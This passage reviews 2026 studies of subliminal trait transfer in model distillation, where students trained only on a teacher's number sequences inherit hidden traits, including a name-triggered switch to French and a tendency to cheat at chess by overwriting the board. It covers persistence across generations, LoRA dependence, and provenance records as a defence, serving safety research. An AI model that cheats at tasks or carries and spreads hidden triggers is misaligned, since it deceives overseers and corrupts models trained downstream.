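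More worrying behaviour can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts containing women's names and to none containing men's names. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students that learned from its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model. In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone.

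The effect can outlast several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten student models, each on filtered numbers from the model before it. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell by about a tenth per generation, from 55.6% in the first student to 21.1% in the tenth. When they removed the usual system prompt, the tenth student never mentioned owls, although the trait was still detectable in its internal signals. These rates may not be typical, because they chose two of the three chains for the unusually large share of the teacher's output that survived the filter.

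Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It appeared when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. Dubiński and colleagues and Vo and colleagues trained all their student models with LoRA, so their results do not contradict this finding. The effect also usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, against 8.9% before training. It is still unknown whether a trait would survive a large developer's full training process. But companies that adapt an existing model often use LoRA, and so could robot sites that send only a small set of added weights.

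Filtering the text does not stop this kind of transfer, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing it require knowing the trait in advance. Using a different base model for the student blocked it in the 2025 experiments with numbers, but Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary prose carried a trait between different kinds of model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can pass through a model's scores even when the model only grades the answers. A developer can still record which model version wrote or graded each training example. If a version later proves faulty, staff will know which examples to remove and which newer models were trained on them.
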